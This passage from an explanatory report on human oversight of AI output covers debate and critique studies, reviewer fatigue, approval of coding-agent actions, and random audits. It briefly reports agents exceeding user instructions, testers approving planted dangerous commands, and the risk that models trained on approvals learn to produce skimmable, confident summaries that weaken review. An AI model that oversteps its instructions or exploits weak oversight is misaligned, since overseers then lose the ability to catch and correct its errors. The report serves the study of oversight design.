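| Opening screen | Question, order record, answer and policy. "A accepts (92%). B rejects (71%)." | Question, order record, answer and policy, with the delivery clause highlighted |
| Reviewer's options | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or cannot tell |
| Next screen | None | "One checker counts from the order date, the other from delivery. In past disputes, 15 of 100 answers were wrong." |
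| Final step | None | Keep or change the answer |

A hurried reviewer who sees the verdicts first may side with the more confident checker and release the error. The other display makes the reviewer compare the dates with the policy before seeing either verdict. A reviewer who overlooked the word "delivery" gets a second chance to notice it when the verdicts appear.

The "cannot tell" option appears before the checkers' views because AI advice can make people less willing to withhold judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong. Higher financial stakes made people who received advice more willing to withhold judgement, but still less willing than people without advice.

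The evidence for the other choices is uneven.

| Choice in the reviewer-first display | Basis |
|---|---|
| Highlight the relevant policy text | Evidence from fact-checking, mainly for inexperienced reviewers. That it helps with disputes is an inference. |
| Withhold verdicts until the reviewer answers | Evidence of less over-reliance, from Fogliato and colleagues and Agudo and colleagues. No consistent evidence of higher overall accuracy. |
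| Offer "cannot tell" before any advice | Evidence that advice discourages this response. That using it improves final decisions is an inference. |
| Leave out the checkers' names | Inference, from experiments in which changing the apparent source made little difference. |
| Leave out their confidence | Inference. A well-calibrated score might help. |
| State the point on which they differ | Inference. Mishra and colleagues propose explaining the conflict but did not test it. |
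| Give the past error rate | Inference. It might also encourage reviewers to accept everything. |

The designer can check whether the second screen is worth keeping by recording reviewers' answers before and after they see it, on cases where the correct answer is known. If 12 reviewers in 500 change a wrong answer to a right one and 11 do the reverse, the screen barely improves accuracy, and removing it would leave time for more reviews.

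## Giving reviewers arguments and critiques from the models

A reviewer who knows only that two checkers disagree still has to judge the whole answer. If each checker's output also includes an argument for its verdict, the reviewer may be able to settle the dispute by finding the weaker step. Suppose two models work through a 1,000-step calculation and get different results. The reviewer can compare the values each model gives for the halfway point. If they differ, the disagreement arose in the first half; otherwise, it arose in the second. Ten rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step, so the reviewer only needs to be able to check that one.

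In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer to a question, a judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a suitably designed debate to decide it correctly. For a million gates that is about 23 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds only one. An earlier theoretical paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is about how to design debates that an honest model can win with limited computing power, even against a dishonest opponent with no such limit.

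These results assume that the judge reads each inspected bit correctly. A human reviewer may find a bad argument convincing, and many disputes can't be narrowed down to one step that a person can check. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether arguments help real reviewers.

### What the reviewer reads

A debate gives the reviewer arguments for both sides. A single critique is one model's assessment of an answer, with no reply. In a consultancy, one model argues for one verdict, and the reviewer can usually question that model. The table applies these formats to the disputed answer about returning a kettle.

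| Format | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Debate | Checker A's argument that the return period began with the order, Checker B's argument that it began with delivery, and their replies to each other |
| Consultancy | Only A's case for accepting the answer, or only B's case for rejecting it, plus replies to the reviewer's questions |
| Single critique | The answer, then B's objection with the delivery clause quoted |

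Most experiments use consultancy as the baseline for debate, and assign the consultant the right answer only half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared the two formats this way and found debate more accurate. With more skilled debaters, debate became more accurate and consultancy became less accurate, presumably because a skilled consultant is also better at defending a wrong answer. In an open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it reached itself, which is closer to how a checker works in practice and a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

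### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both formats on 121 claims about COVID-19, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and could ask questions during the rounds. They had to rely on the arguments, without access to the sources behind them.

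| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Prior beliefs mattered mainly in the consultancies, where mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained 5. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.13), so the study is weak evidence that debate helps one group more than the other.

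Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Debate also improved the calibration of judges' confidence, while consultancy made it worse.

The comparison probably makes debate look better than it is, because the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. The consultancies came first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

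It matters even more that the consultant was right only 50% of the time. The published breakdown implies that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, and in 37% when it was wrong. The checker that accepts the answer is right 85% of the time in the running example's queue of disputes. If judges reacted to that checker as they did to the consultant, about 77% of their verdicts would be right, compared with the 70.1% they achieved with debate. On these figures, judges do better with consultancy than with debate once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time. But reviewers who adopted the checker's verdict every time would be right 85% of the time, so neither format would justify the reviewers' work in that queue.

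### Beliefs corrected and beliefs reversed

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Each person judged only one case and was told not to look anything up. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

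| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Consultants talked people out of right answers (18 of 41) about as often as wrong ones (16 of 39), and left people much more confident but no more accurate. Debates corrected a similar share of wrong answers (19 of 54) but reversed only 4 of 38 right ones.

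The gain from debate was statistically significant. Chance could explain the gap between the two groups' final accuracies, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in reversals. Hearing the other side may mainly help people keep more of their correct answers, which fits the results on COVID-19.

Participants' prior beliefs also affected how much debate helped. Those who started with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, gained more from debate but were still wrong more than half the time. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% for participants whose general belief was correct.

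An accuracy of 57.6% on two-way questions is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The participants had no expertise and no documents, and a reviewer who can open the return policy is in a far better position. The experiment supports giving reviewers both sides of an argument, but not using the argument as a substitute for evidence.

Verdicts that participants gave with more confidence after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people from the study's group experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A designer could accept a reviewer's confident verdicts and pass the rest to a specialist. Discussing the debate in small groups for a few minutes didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

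Good presentation can also help the wrong side win a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which rhetoric designed to exploit cognitive biases shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used it.

### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges, with mixed results. For example, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the other leading models they tested under the same conditions.

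Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In their experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the first model defended its own answer without a critic.

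The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores badly, even if most answers are right. The last two columns show how often judges did their own checking in a sample of cases where they reached the correct verdict.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Change in score with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
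|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Because the better critic and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, the study can't separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

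Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not give the same benefit, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more text.

Judges who read the critiques also scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. A designer with a critic that good could use its verdicts directly and do about as well. A human reviewer adds something only by checking the critic's claims.

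Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using a critic. For human reviewers, the designer could use a sample of cases with known answers to compare the critic's accuracy with that of reviewers working alone. The designer could also plant some false critiques in the sample to see whether reviewers check them.

False critiques also occur naturally. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so their contribution was to filter the critic's objections.

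A small study of critiques also found little benefit from extra rounds. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people answer difficult exam questions after reading two AI answers, with or without two AI critiques of those answers.

| Exam and model | Answers only | With critiques | With critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
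| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

One level of critique helped a little in each of the three cases, and the next level removed some or all of the gain. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgements per figure. If so, the first level of critique led to two, one and five more right answers. These results agree with the finding from model judges but add little support for it.

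### Checking that only confirms

A reviewer who checks a model's argument may become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the reviewer of the kettle case reads only Checker A's argument. The reviewer confirms that the order date is 1 March and that the policy allows 30 days, so the argument looks sound, but the mistake is in a word that A never mentioned.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

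Doing the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The instructions may have contributed. According to the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), the instructions were to spend the time investigating the model's reasons. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points on its list would help a non-expert find the right answer.

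Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they exchanged no messages with the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy raises accuracy while people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't catch the model's other errors, so it stops helping as models improve.

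A preliminary experiment tested whether people who read arguments for both answers would be right more often than if they simply deferred to the model. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped a little, but GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which such a format had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. The studies by Rahman and by Carro did not test open consultancy, because both assigned the consultant its position.

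These results strengthen the case for showing the reviewer a critique from the checker that disagrees, because the critique can direct them to evidence missing from the first argument.

### Time per case

Few of these studies measured time, and none timed debate, consultancy and a single critique on the same task.

| Task | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 claim, debate | About 11 |
| COVID-19 claim, consultancy | About 11 |
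| Exam question, two AI answers | 18 to 25 |
| Exam question, two AI answers and two critiques | 18 to 24 |
| Scientific paper, no assistance | 96 |
| Scientific paper, with an AI report | 25 |

Rahman and colleagues' 11 minutes include writing questions and explaining the final verdict, so they are a poor measure of reading time alone. Debate and consultancy took equally long, but the debate judges had more practice. In Wen and colleagues' study, critiques lengthened the work by up to a minute on two sets of questions and shortened it by four minutes on the third. Carro and colleagues limited the length of the arguments but did not report reading times. Elasky and colleagues used models as judges, so their study has no human reading times.

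The figures for scientific papers come from *FactReview* (2026), which tested a system that checks a paper's claims and writes a report for the reviewer. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. They identified an average of 9.4 known issues per paper with the report, compared with 5.6 without it. The review times include reading the report and checking its evidence. This is the strongest evidence here that a critique can save time, but a reviewer who copied issues from the report would also score well. In a separate part of the study, participants rejected about 15% of the system's findings that no human reviewer had raised, so copying the report would have repeated some mistakes.

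Reading time matters because reviewers can't spend the same minute on two cases. Suppose the 500 daily reviews in the running example take three minutes each, or 25 hours in total, and reviewers read 200 words a minute.

| Added material | Minutes per case | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 500 |
| One critique of 100 words | 3.5 | 428 |
| Debate of 600 words | 6 | 250 |
| Interactive debate, as in the COVID-19 study | 11 | 136 |

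To be worth the time, a critique would have to make each review about 17% more valuable, and the 600-word debate would have to double a review's value. Few debates would do that if most of the benefit comes from the first objection, as it did with model judges. A reasonable compromise, which none of these studies tested, is to show reviewers the critique and let them open the other checker's reply when they can't decide the case without it.

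## How reviewing load changes the quality of review

The 500 daily reviews in the running example are an upper limit. When reviewers work close to it, cases wait longer for a verdict, and reviewers catch fewer errors because they get tired or used to approving things.

Waits grow because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model from queueing theory, cases arrive at random and a single reviewer, or a team that behaves like one, takes them in turn. If review times also vary at random, the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict is

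mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a team can review 500 cases a day and 450 arrive, the average wait is 1/50 of a day, or about 10 minutes of an eight-hour day. If 495 arrive, it is 1/5 of a day, or 96 minutes. Ten per cent more cases make the wait ten times longer because a team with almost no spare time takes a long time to clear the backlog from a busy hour.

The formula applies only while arrivals stay below capacity. In the running example, two checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 disagree on about 531 answers a day, so a queue of disagreements grows by about 31 a day. After 30 days it holds about 930 cases, and a new case waits nearly two days. If the checkers' errors are independent, the queue grows by 563 a day. A new checker can overload a team that used to keep up. This might have happened at the London screening centre where the AI reader more than doubled arbitrations.

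The team could clear the 531 cases by working 6% faster, but that would be worthwhile only if accuracy fell very little. Suppose reviewers normally fix 80% of the errors they see. If 15% of disputed answers are wrong, they correct 60 errors in 500 reviews. At the faster pace, they would correct more than 60 only if they still fixed over 75% of the errors they saw.

### Models of a tiring reviewer

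Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. A language model gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer, who catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews, called the capacity:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

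With a capacity of 25, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls to 60% by the 45th review and is only 20% from the 65th on. If the system escalates too few actions, dangerous ones with low risk scores go ahead without review, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer misses more of the dangerous ones. The last two columns give the share of dangerous actions that went ahead for either reason.

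| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, fatigue makes extra reviews harmful only if the risk score is better than chance. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 faces 100 actions in random order, 10 of them dangerous, and the risk score picks out 50 that include 9 of the dangerous ones. Reviewing those 50 catches about 7.8 dangerous actions. Reviewing all 100 catches about 5.6, because the extra 50 contain only one dangerous action and take attention away from the other nine.

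The order of review matters too. If the reviewer could take the 50 high-scoring actions first, reviewing all 100 would catch about 8.1. A team that can sort its queue, like the one with the disputed answers in the running example, can therefore avoid most of the problem. Someone supervising an agent usually can't sort the actions, because they arrive one at a time and the agent waits for each answer.

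The percentages in the table come from a simulation on 125 actions, with no human reviewers. Turan chose hard cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary work. The simulation also assumes a steep fatigue curve.

Turan takes the idea of a reviewer who tires as the system escalates more from FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. FALCON's simulated reviewers improve over the first few cases as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve:

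accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k · (cases so far − midpoint)))

where k sets how sharp the decline is. With one of the paper's settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 cases, passes 85% at the 75th and levels off at 70%. FALCON counts the cases a person has handled and learns by trial and error when to send the next one, within limits on the person's share of the work. It may send a hard case to the person early in a session but leave an equally hard one to the model later on.

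On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 points more accurate than the best method that ignored fatigue, averaged over different divisions of the work. On one set, the lead was 5 points when the simulated reviewers tired quickly and 0.8 points when they hardly tired. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so it can't be used to decide how long a break should be.

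One of FALCON's tests used a curve measured on radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Turan assumed a much steeper decline. If the reviewer of the 100 actions tired at the radiologists' rate, reviewing all of them would catch about 7.2 dangerous ones, and reviewing only the high-scoring 50 would catch about 6.8. Whether extra reviews make a system less safe therefore depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which a designer has to measure on the actual work.

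### How people handle approval requests

People's attention seems to drop much further when an agent repeatedly asks them for permission to run a command or change a file. This is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of such requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

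An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each session, a research vendor working for Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used the study to justify making that classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even if it does, shorter sessions would only have brought the rate back to 17%, since most testers who saw the command early, before they had much time to tire, also approved it.

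Attention also depends on the kind of request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A designer can't assume that a careful code reviewer will be equally careful with permission requests.

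Some people avoid the work of reviewing by turning review off. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

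People who review agents' finished code also approve more of it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), repeat reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Habit could explain this, but so could better code or reviewers learning which changes to trust. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the approved changes were actually correct.

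Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about prescriptions or tests, and researchers have studied how doctors' acceptance of these warnings changes with workload. A falling acceptance rate is a sign that doctors have stopped weighing each warning separately, whereas for people reviewing an agent's requests, the sign is a rising rate.

### When errors are rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session, so rarity may explain some of the early misses that fatigue can't.

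Good checkers make errors rarer for the people who review after them. In the running example, someone reviewing 50 answers a day, each accepted by two independent checkers, would come across an error about once every nine days.

A model can also check less when it is told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed AI-written drafts and could look up lines in companies' financial statements. The model checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four sessions. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The model was responding to the stated rate, not getting tired, so the result isn't evidence about people. But a designer who tells a checker that the generator is usually right may get less checking.

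### Whether fewer requests would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies build and deploy agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to approve one request after another while pursuing their own goals, and an agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than they can follow. Users also get less practice because the agent does the work, so they are badly prepared for the unusual cases where they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

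Careless approvals might also affect the agents. If developers train a model using approval as a sign of success, it can learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful.

The support for this argument is uneven. Much of the evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation and AI use. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on the interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, and the two papers share an author. None of these studies tested the prediction about the training loop.

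If agents ask too often and about the wrong things, fewer and better-chosen requests could restore reviewers' attention. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose pausing an agent only where human judgement affects the safety or usefulness of the outcome, and letting routine work continue within set limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers some support, citing usage data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. These users may be supervising agents by interrupting them instead of routinely approving their actions.

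Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply, and they too recommend specifying what an agent may do without asking. But they disagree that better software is enough. It can't give a reviewer the expertise to judge a request, and fewer requests could reduce the practice that maintains this expertise.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the effect of fewer approval requests on 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's instructions. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model cleared eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond instructions. The third group first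 wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model selects | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Cutting the number of requests by almost half did not raise the share of oversteps blocked. People who saw only the model's selection spent 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for those who saw everything. Most of the requests they saw were oversteps, but they approved slightly more of the oversteps than the people who saw everything did. The group with its own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps that came back to them.

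This is a weak test of fatigue, because 18 requests in about two minutes are unlikely to tire anyone. Some of the oversteps may also have been welcome, since at least 84% of those asked in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan added people to the third group later, without random assignment. The results still suggest that a shorter queue won't help much if reviewers don't see what is wrong with the actions in it.

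### Adjusting the load

A designer can limit how many cases each reviewer handles. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, level of risk and period. They also recommend tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them, how often reviewers overrule the system and whether they catch planted errors. When the load exceeds the maximum, they say, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Routing software such as DeCCaF can enforce such limits, but someone has to set them.

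The value of a review is a starting point for limiting how many cases each reviewer handles. Suppose reviewers of the disputed answers overturn 2% of the right ones, and overturning a right answer does as much harm as leaving a wrong one. Ignoring reviewers' time, reviews do more good than harm if they fix more than about 11% of the errors they see. Reviewers who tired like the radiologists would still fix far more than that after 100 cases, but reviewers whose rate fell to the testers' 5% would do more harm than good. If a rested colleague is available, the limit should come well before reviews become harmful.

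Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks spread the load. If reviewers tire at the same rate as the radiologists, splitting 100 cases between two rested reviewers would raise their average rate of correct recalls only from 72% to 75%. The gain would be larger if they tire faster. Rotation can also preserve skills if reviewers spend some time doing the underlying work without AI. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people for the same reason.

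In batching, an agent completes a unit of work and presents all its changes together. The reviewer makes fewer decisions and can see how the actions fit together, which helps when harm builds up over several harmless-looking steps. But a batch takes time to fill. If 450 cases arrive each day and reviewers take them 50 at a time, the average case waits about 26 minutes before anyone can start on it. One careless approval also lets the whole batch through, and batching doesn't suit irreversible actions.

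Slowing the generator reduces the reviewers' load, but it also deprives users of many answers. To bring the 531 daily disagreements down to 450, the generator in the running example would have to produce about 8,500 answers a day instead of 10,000. Withholding 81 disputed answers without review would shorten the queue just as much, and users would lose only those 81 answers instead of about 1,500. Slowing down makes more sense for agents whose every action needs approval, because none of their actions can be set aside as low priority.

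Automatically allowing reversible actions removes some requests for approval. In Anthropic's auto mode, the agent can read files without asking. It can also edit files within the project, because the user can undo those edits with version control. A classifier examines riskier actions, such as commands that could delete data elsewhere. If it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

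In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Being able to undo an action also helps only if someone notices the mistake before other work depends on it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

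## Random audits of cases that no model flagged

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can count the errors the checkers caught but not the ones the checkers missed. The miss rate is the share of all wrong answers that got through, so calculating it requires an estimate of the unflagged errors. In the running example, reviewers of 500 disagreements find about 75 errors a day whether 20 or 60 others reach users unflagged.

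Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because doctors often order a definitive test only for patients with an abnormal screening result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
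|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each row up to its whole group lowers this to 67 of 117, or 57%. But the corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%.

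Checking only the cases a model flags can be just as misleading. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the jobs that were not remote, so a check of the flagged advertisements would have been reassuring. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the similar remote jobs it caught. As a result, an analysis using its labels underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Having the model label more advertisements would not have helped, because it would have kept missing the same kind of job.

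### Labels that come only from flagged cases

Training checkers on human verdicts from flagged cases can badly distort their calibration. This could happen, for example, if two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the designer uses the reviewed disagreements to estimate how reliable Checker A's verdicts are.

| | In the queue of disagreements | Among all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when A accepts | 15% | 1.1% |
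| Wrong when A rejects | 15% | 46% |

In the queue, A's verdict appears to carry no information because the queue leaves out every answer on which B agreed with A, including most of the answers that A judged correctly. A designer who recalibrated A on the queue's labels would conclude that A was useless.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, study this problem of "selective labels", in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge grants release. They warn that standard corrections for a biased sample often fail to fix the problem. Retraining repeatedly can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining only on cases with known outcomes can produce a model arbitrarily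 far from the one that complete labels would lead to.

### Known selection probabilities

Designers can address this by reviewing some cases at random and recording each case's chance of selection. If that chance is never zero, they can weight each reviewed case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, both checkers accept about 8,859 answers a day, and 60 of those are wrong. If people audit 100 of the accepted answers at random, each has a 1.13% chance of selection, and each audited answer represents about 89 accepted answers. A designer who wants to recalibrate the checkers also needs people to review a few randomly chosen answers that both rejected.

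A computer should select the cases at random, since an auditor who picks cases that look interesting changes the selection probabilities in an unknown way. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that gives no verdict if the data omit a required group, but cannot detect undeclared selection bias. The paper also shows that an offline audit cannot supply missing facts about how a system behaves in use, so the designer needs new evidence after release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in randomly selected AI outputs, including whether people found each defect during review, before release, or after release.

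### Splitting the budget

Suppose the designer moves 100 of the 500 daily reviews from disagreements to random audits of accepted answers, and reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewers then correct about 60 errors a day in the disagreements instead of 75. They find about 0.7 errors a day in the audits, so they correct about 14 fewer errors a day overall.

The designer learns from these audits how many errors the checkers share. Over 30 days, 3,000 audits find about 20 errors, compared with about 7 if the checkers' errors were independent. A cut-off of 13 errors would distinguish the two cases with less than a 4% chance of a mistake either way. One week would not be enough, because the expected counts would be about 5 and 2, and either count could easily occur by chance in both cases.

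Twenty errors in 3,000 audits correspond to about 59 unflagged errors a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 91. This estimate is rough but good enough to justify looking for a better second checker. The system forgoes about 430 corrections during the month of audits. If the designer used the results to catch half of the unflagged errors, the system would make up that loss in about two weeks, and the designer could then cut back the audits.

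Designers who want to look at the results every day and stop once the numbers look good can use a confidence sequence, which, unlike an ordinary confidence interval, stays valid however often they look. However, it can require more checks than a random sample whose size is fixed in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used a confidence sequence to audit 30,908 labels, of which about 8% were wrong. Its method typically needed 1,394 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points, while a fixed-size sample would have needed about 740.

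### When an audit finds nothing

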